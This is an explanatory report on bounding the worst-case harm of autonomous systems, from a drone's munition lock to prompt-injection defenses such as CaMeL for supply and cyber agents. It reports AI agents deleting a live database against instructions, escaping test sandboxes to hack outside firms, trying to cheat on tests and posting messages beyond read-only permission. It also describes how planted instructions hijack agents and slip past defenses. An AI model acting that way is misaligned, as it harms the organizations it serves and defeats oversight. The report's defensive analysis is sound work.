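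Engineers disagree about whether filters or switches run more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters based on barrier functions remove chattering, the rapid flipping that switches can cause. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a problem of such filters and prefers Simplex for machines with little computing power. Simplex is the better place to start for the search drone, because the drone carries nobody who would feel a sudden stop and "brake until it hovers" is an easy rule to verify.

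### The ground-collision system

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from a system that protects human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

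The system constantly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery maneuver now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system takes over. The maneuver is always the same, which makes it easier to verify and easier for pilots to trust.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with the company, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. AFRL also attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flights into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of them. Both counts leave out any crashes that the system failed to stop, so they are better evidence that it works than of its success rate.

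The system's designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then don't interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refueling, and pilots can interrupt a maneuver or switch the system off entirely. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

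The drone's designers should keep the order but can't copy the details. If a part that Auto GCAS depends on breaks, the system must not start a maneuver, which does no harm because a trained pilot is still flying. The drone has no pilot on board, so if the guard on its munitions loses a sensor, the harmless response is to lock the munitions.

### The X-62A

The Air Force tests AI pilots on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where it flies, machine learning had long been prohibited because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. To address this, the Air Force put safety pilots aboard who could disconnect the AI at any time. AI agents first flew the jet in December 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Later the AI flew dogfights over Edwards, and the safety pilots never had to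 disconnect it.

That is encouraging about the AI, but it gives almost no information about the protection, which nobody needed to use. The same is true of most of the jet's recent achievements. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an agent learning to dodge missiles, again with safety pilots aboard. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes an agent intercepting a live target 27 times over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force account, adds that tests in April 2026 included improved safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, but it doesn't report how well the rules worked.

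*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more direct test of a guard on the same jet. The team carried out five flights and 14 tests in September 2024 with a human pilot whose job included trying to break the limits. The pilot flew toward forbidden airspace, approached an altitude floor and ceiling, and tried to exceed the force limits.

Their guard mixes two commands,

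$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h},$$

where the backup is a level turn of 180 degrees, $h$ is the room left and $\beta$ sets how late the guard steps in. Far from a limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot is in control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is one and the backup takes over completely.

The jet never crossed the airspace boundary or the altitude limits. It exceeded the force limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. The guard's mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The jet also bobbed up and down while the pilot was pushing against an altitude limit. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, which no rule covered.

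This is the most useful flight evidence for a weapon's guard because someone was trying to defeat the guard being tested. But by the formula for runs of successes and failures, 14 tests without a serious breach are consistent with a breach rate as high as 19 percent. The pilot in these flights was also human, although the guard would treat an AI's commands the same way. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar guard on a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The closest match to the search drone is an earlier test of Singletary and colleagues' method, which stopped a four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometers per hour before it reached a virtual wall.

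### Locking the munitions

A guard on the drone's flight limits where it can go, but capping releases requires a separate guard on the weapon. The AI can only request a release, and the backup is to keep the munition locked. The lock could be a switch in the wire that powers the release mechanism. The switch would close only if the drone was inside its area, fewer than 40 minutes had passed since launch, and a commander had approved the release. If the lock lost power, the switch would stay open and the munition would stay locked.

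The cap is hard to enforce because it applies to the whole fleet. If each drone counted the fleet's releases from radio messages, an enemy could jam the radio so that no drone counted the others' releases, and the fleet could then release all 100 munitions. It would be safer for the commander's station to issue four single-use codes with each approval, with each code tied to one munition on one drone. A munition without a code would stay locked whatever the AI did, and even if the radio failed.

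This moves the danger to the station. An enemy who broke into it could issue 100 codes, so the code generator should be a separate device that needs a physical key and has no connection to the network that updates the recognizer.

The lock doesn't use images, so it can't tell a launcher from a bus, but painted patterns can't affect it. It can therefore enforce a worst-case limit, which a second image recognizer cannot do.

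### What the Commission and the aviation standard ask for

The lock and the monitor do much of what the Commission wanted from "self-protecting" and "self-checking" components. The lock would reject an impossible position, and the monitor checks the AI's commands before passing them on. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking incoming data and using "heartbeat" signals, regular messages whose absence means a part has failed.

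But a fault or intruder that corrupts the recognizer's computer may also corrupt any check running on it, a weakness that a separate guard avoids. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex part can't damage the simple one, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers listed. Sha's group proposed building the simple part into a programmable chip, where errors in the main computer's operating system can't reach it. NSCAI asked for secure monitoring as well as self-checks, and a careful program would treat that as a request for separate hardware.

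The relevant aviation standard is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by ASTM, a private standards organization. It offers an alternative to design-time assurance, which means showing before flight that a complex function is correct. Under the alternative, runtime assurance, builders surround the function with monitors and backups that meet the usual requirements. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard began with the Simplex pattern, and its second edition allowed filters. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasons for the revision. The drone's contractor could follow the standard for the guard on the drone's flight. The standard fits the munition lock less well, because the main threat to the lock is an intruder.

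### How guards fail

A guard can enforce all its rules and still allow harm that none of them covers. The X-62A's guard enforced its altitude rules while the jet lost speed. The drone's guard might correctly stop it at the edge of the area but leave it hovering over a road until the battery ran out. Each rule should therefore correspond to a hazard from the risk assessment, and any hazard without a rule needs another protection or an official's signature accepting the risk.

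Crews may switch off a working guard if it raises false alarms. One pilot who took part in research on Auto GCAS said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Suppose the drone's guard wrongly interrupts one sortie in 50 and stops a real breach on one in 5,000. Over the fleet's 5,000 sorties, crews will see about 100 false alarms and one real save, and they will be tempted to switch the guard off long before the save. A smaller buffer would reduce false alarms but let more real breaches through.

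Other guards have no completely safe backup. Hovering is fairly safe for a drone that can do it, but it makes the drone easy to shoot down. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so its backup might be to circle over a place known to be safe. A released munition may have no backup at all, so the lock has to act before release.

Two rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. A guard that deals with the most urgent danger first may make the aircraft climb to avoid the ground and cross the airspace boundary. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the optimization inside a barrier-function guard can have no solution when the motors cannot do what the safety rules require. It gives conditions,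 for systems with simple dynamics, under which engineers can rule this out in advance. Before the drone flies, somebody should at least decide which rule gives way.

Sensors are the most likely weak point in wartime. Auto GCAS, for example, depends on satellite navigation and a terrain map, as AFRL explains. If a drone's autopilot and its guard both use satellite navigation, an enemy can broadcast a false signal that shifts the drone's reported position by 1 meter every second. A check that rejects sudden jumps would accept each small step. Over 40 minutes the steps would add up to 2.4 kilometers, more than half the width of the search area, and the guard would detect no breach. The guard should compare the satellite position with motion sensors, which a radio signal can't alter, although cheap ones drift within minutes. Limits on fuel and time also help, because they work even when the drone's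 position is unknown.

An enemy can also trigger a safeguard on purpose. If false signals make every drone hover or lock its munitions, the fleet does no harm but is also useless, and the launchers escape. The commander has to accept that risk or pay for better sensors. Making the lock easy to override would remove the limit on the harm a failure can do.

### Two protections and one cause

A common-cause failure, like the one that makes two drones with the same recognizer repeat each other's mistakes, can also defeat a guard that judges targets. Suppose the recognizer wrongly reports a launcher once in 100 cases, and a guard meant to catch such errors misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 100,000. But the correct formula is

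$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{recognizer fails}) \times P(\text{guard misses, given that the recognizer failed}),$$

and the second factor equals one in 1,000 only if the guard's misses have nothing to do with the recognizer's errors.

Suppose the guard measures the vehicle's length in the same picture. An enemy who bolts drainpipes to a truck can fool the recognizer every time. The pipes also make the truck look longer, so the guard misses the recognizer's mistake half the time.

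| | Independent guard, misses 1 in 1,000 | Guard on the same camera, misses 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer errs by accident, 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Enemy forces the error every time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

The two protections have gone from one failure in 100,000 to one in two, although neither component has changed. Even one in 1,000 is optimistic during an attack, because an enemy who learns about the guard will try to fool it too.

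Building the two parts separately doesn't make them independent. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in 1984, and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The question mattered because engineers were proposing to run several versions of a program at once and accept the majority's answer. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

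Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. Some of the mistakes came from shared misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. The program by the student with the most experience of real-time software shared several faults with other programs.

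Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 19. From the published counts, two or more of three programs picked at random would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 failures for an average single program. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted about one failure in a million, underestimating the rate by a factor of more than 30.

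Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from short programs written for a single problem, and they did not conclude that engineers should never use multiple versions. Supporters of the method still criticized them, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low.

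The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. A contractor could now have language models write ten versions of the drone's guard in an afternoon. If one model writes all ten, they may share its misconceptions. Any error in the specification will affect all ten, whichever models write them.

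Knight and Leveson suggest learning from hardware engineers, who look for shared causes of failure and change the design to remove them. For the drone, this means giving the guard a different kind of sensor and its own power supply, and asking people who haven't worked on the recognizer to write the guard's rules.

### Questions for a proposed guard

A reviewer doesn't need to understand the AI to find out whether its guard is any good. These questions cover most of what can go wrong:

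- What does each rule forbid, in numbers, and which hazards have no rule?
- Would the limit still hold if an enemy wrote every command the AI sends?
- Which sensors, computers, power supplies and code does the guard share with the AI?
- Who measured the drone's braking and delay, and did they do it in strong wind with both munitions aboard?
- What is the backup, and where would it leave the drone if it lasted an hour?
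- Which rule gives way when two conflict, and who decided?
- What happens when the guard itself loses power or receives false data? For the munitions, the answer should be that they lock.
- How often will it step in wrongly, who can switch it off, and who finds out when they do?
- Has anyone outside the company tried to defeat it in flight?
- Which changes to the drone mean checking the guard again? Retraining the recognizer may not, but a heavier munition does, because it lengthens the stopping distance.

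## Building the limit into software agents

The drone's guard works because the drone takes time to cover the 60 meters it needs to stop. A software agent, which acts through email, databases and payments, has no stopping distance. Once it has sent a file or a payment, a backup controller can't stop the transfer, so the guard has to check every action before it takes effect.

An agent also reads text that an enemy may have written, and in the contest on hidden instructions, persistent attackers got past all 13 models they tried. An agent can do whatever its permissions allow, anywhere on the network, within seconds, and fuel and munitions don't limit its reach.

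*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends that developers treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Training the model to resist attacks still helps, but the limits have to be enforced outside it, by a small piece of software that every request must pass through and that the agent can't alter.

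### A supply agent with a spending cap

Suppose an Army supply office has an agent that reads suppliers' email and orders spare parts. This example is hypothetical, but the Army's Project ARIA includes AI-driven supply chain management, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

The office's purchasing account holds $20 million, and the agent has the same permissions as a senior clerk. An enemy breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends a message with a hidden instruction that takes over the agent. If the agent can place a $10,000 order every second, it empties the account in about 33 minutes.

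Now suppose the payment system refuses any order above $10,000 and any order after the fifth each day. The most the agent can waste is

$$\$10{,}000 \times 5 = \$50{,}000 \text{ a day},$$

or one four-hundredth of the account. This holds however the model behaves, as long as the payment system enforces it. A sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to spend no more than $50,000 would not be a limit, because the attacker's text might override it.

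The total loss also depends on how long the fraud goes unnoticed. If a clerk compares orders with deliveries once a week, the worst case is $350,000. The cap also has to apply to the account rather than to each agent, since ten agents with separate caps could waste $500,000 a day.

The cap makes the agent less useful. A person has to handle any order for a $60,000 gearbox, and on a day when the brigade needs 40 parts, 35 orders wait for a clerk. The office could loosen the cap for parts and suppliers on approved lists, provided the agent can't edit the lists. A hijacked agent could then order far too many brake pads but couldn't pay an unknown supplier. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which every action needs a temporary authorization valid only for that action, so an authorization for a $900 order couldn't be used for a $9,000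 one.

Money is only one of the things an enemy might want:

| Harm | With full permissions | With the cap | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted or stolen money | $20 million in about half an hour | $50,000 a day | The cap itself |
| Parts that never arrive | Every open order canceled | No change | No permission to cancel orders |
| Deleted records | Everything the agent can edit | No change | Read-only access and backups |
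| Leaked records | Everything the agent can read | No change | Fewer records, or no way to send them out |

A software agent can delete data even when no one is attacking it. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood report in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that in July 2025 an agent belonging to the startup Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to.

Leaks may be the most serious harm on the list. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom gave the hypothetical example of a military logistics system with access to properly protected data on maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments. When someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces an assessment of weak points that no single document contained. That assessment would be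 worth more to an enemy than $50,000 worth of brake pads, and the agent could send it out without spending any money.

### Taking permissions away

The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The supply agent doesn't need to delete stock records or change a supplier's bank details, so the office should remove those permissions before considering more complex protections.

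Restricting an agent further makes it less useful, because its tasks vary from one request to the next. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defense that hides most of an agent's tools from it. On simulated banking tasks, no attack succeeded in 576 attacked runs, but the agent completed only 25.0 percent of its work, compared with 86.6 percent without the defense. Some designers openly accept this tradeoff. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs that protect agents by preventing them from taking on arbitrary tasks.

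Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out. For example, an agent that can read the stock list and email suppliers can send the list to anyone who controls a supplier's mailbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviewed eleven real attacks on agents and found that all eleven involved a failure to control where information went, while about half involved excessive permissions.

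### How CaMeL separates commands from text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known design for controlling both what an agent does and where its information goes. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one language model plans and uses tools while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Applied to the supply office, an officer's request to "order the filters quoted in the supplier's latest email" would go through these steps:

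1. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the part number, quantity and price, and places the order.
2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the second model reads it. This model can only fill in blanks, such as a number for the quantity.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
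5. Before each action, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy. It might allow an order only if the delivery address came from the Army's own records, and otherwise refuse or ask the officer.

An instruction in the email to send the stock list to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model reading the email can't add one. The email can still change a value, for example by raising the quantity from 20 to 900. The tag shows that the number came from the supplier, so a policy can limit it.

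These checks are fixed rules, which is why Willison trusts them more than a second AI that catches most attacks but not all.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, to which they add planted instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks. Completion rates were lower in 2026 reruns. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), it let through 0.4 percent of attacks and finished 40.4 percent of ordinary tasks. Progent, which applies permission rules to each use of a tool, let through 5.4 percent and finished 82.1 percent.

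Both papers promote rival designs, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so neither is a neutral test. A third rerun, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), gave a similar figure and helps explain it. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks with its policies on and about twice as many with them off. The data rules therefore block more tasks than fixing the plan before anything reads the email does. This is because much legitimate work requires acting on what an outsider wrote, such as paying the price a supplier quoted.

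Fixing the plan early also has a drawback. If the email reports that the filter is discontinued and offers a substitute, the program may have no step for that, and a person has to take over. Benchmark tasks probably understate this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on more changeable tasks, and the best completed 53.4 percent, compared with about 80 percent on AgentDojo.

### What CaMeL cannot stop

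CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Garby and colleagues built an agent on similar principles, with machine-checked proofs that untrusted data can't get around its rules. The agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. Three other designs, including CaMeL, left similar cases unsolved, which matters a great deal to a supply office.

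A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a true invoice from a false one if both arrive from the supplier's mailbox. Forbidding all payments based on email would defeat the purpose of the agent. The spending cap is more useful here because it limits the loss on a false invoice to $10,000 even if the invoice goes undetected.

CaMeL also assumes that the planning model can be trusted. A worst-case limit has to hold even if an enemy poisoned the model during training, and a poisoned planner could write "send the stock list to a stranger" into the program itself. Only the policies could then block the message, so an office that turned them off to get more work done would lose its protection against a poisoned planner.

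Garby and colleagues found that the tagging can also leak. The interpreter tags a value when a secret causes it to change, but not when a secret causes it to stay the same, so a program can reveal a secret without copying it. Each leak reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but CaMeL retries failed programs, and an attacker could use the retries to extract the rest of the secret.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the agent tells the user in its final answer. A summary of the supplier's email could repeat a planted line asking the officer to forward a file, and the officer might do it. Tallam and Miller also expect the policies to be hard to maintain, because each tool needs its own and a large organization may have hundreds of tools.

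### Designs that followed in 2026

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL checks actions one at a time, so a forbidden ninth step stops the plan only after the first eight have taken effect. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests that map against rules such as "no order above $10,000 without an earlier approval". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

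Many older military systems have no interface for programs, so an agent has to use them as a person would, by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's separation can work for such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover in advance what might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan went unused. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the strongest unprotected agents.

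An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, for example with a fake pop-up window that resembles one the planner expected. Every branch of the supply agent's plan therefore has to be acceptable, including those the planner never expects to use. A branch that reads "if the supplier's page requests it, update the bank details" would let an attacker substitute their own account.

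### Asking a person, but rarely

An office could also have a person approve every action, but people can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. The blog Hyrax reports a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

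An automatic reviewer caught 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic makes that reviewer and was arguing for its use, but even if the figure is exact, the reviewer doesn't limit the worst a failure can do. It missed 116 commands, and an enemy would look for commands like those.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. They seem to read a plan and click through a stream of small requests. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk, which would give the supply office three groups:

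- The agent reads stock levels without asking.
- It changes a delivery date after a quick confirmation.
- It adds a new supplier only after two people have approved.

If the third group produces two requests a week, the officers have time to telephone the supplier on a number they already had.

### Isolation, and how it failed in 2026

Isolation means running an agent in a sealed environment, often called a sandbox, with no path to anything it could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. Isolation also doesn't prevent misuse of what the sandbox allows, so if the supply agent can send email, an attacker who hijacks it can use it to email secrets.

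In 2026 several sandboxes failed at organizations that specialize in testing AI. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations. A setup error had given the models internet access they weren't supposed to have, and they mistook real targets for part of the exercise, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on their test, while Anthropic found no sign that its own were.

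In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorized actions by agents in its own tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026). In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, which its first search had missed because it relied on AI to read the records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on at least ten outside websites, although their instructions allowed them only to read, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026).

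The models' break-ins at other organizations show that a sandbox can be open when its owners believe it is closed. A connection meant for reading can also carry messages out. AI Forge lists provably secure confinement among its research challenges, which suggests that no contractor can simply supply it today. The break-ins don't show that a supply agent would attack anyone, because the models were taking hacking tests and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for its test.

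The supply office also has to plan for a hijacking that may take months to notice. Anthropic's first three cases went back as far as April, and nobody at the company knew until late July. Gregory Allen, a former official at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Bloomberg that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them". If a hijacked supply agent went unnoticed for 90 days, the $50,000 daily cap would allow a loss of $4.5 million. The supply office should therefore add a monthly cap to the daily one, and have the payment system stop at the monthly cap until someone has audited the orders.

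### Teams of agents

Organizations increasingly use teams of agents in which one coordinates and the others do specialized jobs. Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, all running CaMeL without data policies. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

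The first two agents treated the planted text as data and did not act on it. The coordinator then summarized that data in its request to the third agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a command and sent the email. In a supply office, a planted sentence could pass the same way from the agent that reads email to the agent that makes payments.

They propose giving agents two channels, one for commands and one for data, and having the interpreter block any command that contains data from a tool. They tested this with five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time against unprotected teams, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and never with the two channels.

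The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence for the design, because GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack with no protection. The attacks in the benchmark are also probably weaker than a determined enemy's. A better reason to trust the design is that it blocks the path itself, whatever the planted sentence contains. It also reduces task completion only slightly more than CaMeL alone does. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

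The remedy assumes a hierarchy in which each agent has one boss. Agents that share a message board or talk as equals need other rules, which the researchers leave for later work. Permissions also need to be checked across the whole team, because an agent that cannot read deployment records may still be able to approve another agent's request to read them.

### Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, is building such a team. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, has mapped out a Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). By August, 17 groups of agents were scanning the network every day, and the Army had chosen not to use the leading commercial models, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber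 command*.

US Army Cyber Command widens its agents' permissions in steps. Each agent learns one job and practices in a sandbox, then must qualify, much as a soldier would, before it works on missions. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that no agent may accept operational risk on its own. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides task by task which agents may work unsupervised, but as of October a person still checked all their work.

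Giving each agent one job applies the principle of least privilege, and starting it in a sandbox catches many accidents while they can do little damage. But a good record is weak evidence that an agent will withstand an attack. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA. An agent that has read 10,000 ordinary network logs correctly may still fail on the first one that an intruder wrote to mislead it. Before letting an agent work alone, the board should therefore ask how much damage an enemy who controlled it could do with its new permissions.

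Human checking will also get harder. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Checking all of that work carefully gives up much of the gain in speed, and a person who skims it will probably approve nearly everything.

The hardest decision is what agents may do against intruders. In October the Army was about to pick two companies for Project Griffin, which will build agents that respond to attacks on its networks, and had not settled which actions to allow the agents. An agent that can disconnect infected computers is valuable, but an enemy who fools it could make it disconnect a headquarters during a battle. The Army could let the agent disconnect at most 20 computers an hour and none on a protected list. That would limit the damage from a fooled agent, but it would be too slow against an attack that infects 500 machines in an hour, so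 commanders would need to decide in advance who can raise the limit and how quickly.

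## Showing that the limit holds

An officer who has to sign for the search drones can study the munition lock and the code station and still want evidence that the fleet won't release a fifth munition on one approval. Testing provides some of that evidence, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What a clean record proves

The formula for a run of failed attacks also works for a device's failures. If engineers run $n$ independent trials without one, the highest failure rate $p$ that still fits the record at 95 percent confidence is

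$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the device fails less than once in 1,000 tries, and a claim of one in 100,000 takes 300,000. A single failure along the way raises the first figure to about 4,700 trials.

The test also often rejects good equipment. A device with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a device needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000. A contractor therefore has to build a device far more reliable than the claim requires, or pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

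Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, researchers at NASA, looked at systems such as airliner controls, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, proving that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

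In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems", Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If engineers know only that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs another $s$ hours without failing is about $t/(t+s)$. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. By the same formula, the drone program would need 495,000 sorties without a failure to have a 99 percent chance of flying its planned 5,000 without one. Engineers usually know more, such as how carefully the developers worked, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this adds only modestly to what testing can prove. They concluded that nobody could, at the time, validate extreme dependability in a system that relies on complex software.

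### Why the lock is easier to test than the recognizer

Flight records alone can't show that the munition lock fails on no more than one sortie in a million, because that would take 3 million sorties without a lock failure. A bench rig that sends the lock one forbidden request a second can send 3 million in 35 days.

The lock's logic is also small enough to check completely. It depends on the drone's position, the time since launch and the commander's approval. Each condition is either met or not, so testers can try all eight combinations and confirm that the lock opens only when all three are met. They cannot test the recognizer on every possible picture, because even a gray picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take more than $10^{24,000}$ forms. Retraining also invalidates the recognizer's test record, because the new model is in effect a different device, but the lock's record remains valid.

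The 3 million bench requests count as 3 million trials only if they differ in ways that could affect whether the lock holds. Sending the same request to the same warm lock all month is closer to a single trial. The testers should vary temperature, vibration, battery charge and the age of the parts, and use locks from several production batches. Even then, bench tests won't reveal a maintenance cable that bypasses the lock and powers the release mechanism directly.

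### Trials that an enemy chooses

If testers show the recognizer 15,000 randomly chosen civilian vehicles and it reports no launchers, they can claim a false-report rate below one in 5,000, but only for ordinary traffic.

In symbols, random trials put a ceiling on the average failure rate over the conditions $D$ that the testers sampled, while an enemy gets the worst rate over the set $A$ of everything it can arrange:

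$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{fail}(x)\big] \quad \text{against} \quad \max_{x \in A}\, \text{fail}(x).$$

The left side can be one in 5,000 while the right side is close to 1, as with the trucks disguised with drainpipes. The trials aren't independent either, because an enemy that finds a working trick repeats it.

The lock has the same problem. If each release needs an eight-digit code and the lock allows five guesses, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 20 million chance of success. An enemy who steals a valid code succeeds every time. Bench tests with random guesses can't reveal that risk, so testers also have to look for ways a code could be stolen.

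### Attacking the system as an enemy would

Red teams do that looking. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a team which attacks only the AI components, or only the ordinary software, doesn't properly imitate an adversary, since real attackers ignore the distinction. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that most AI red teams hunt for flaws in the model and overlook its users and surroundings. For the drone, a program office could organize the work in six steps:

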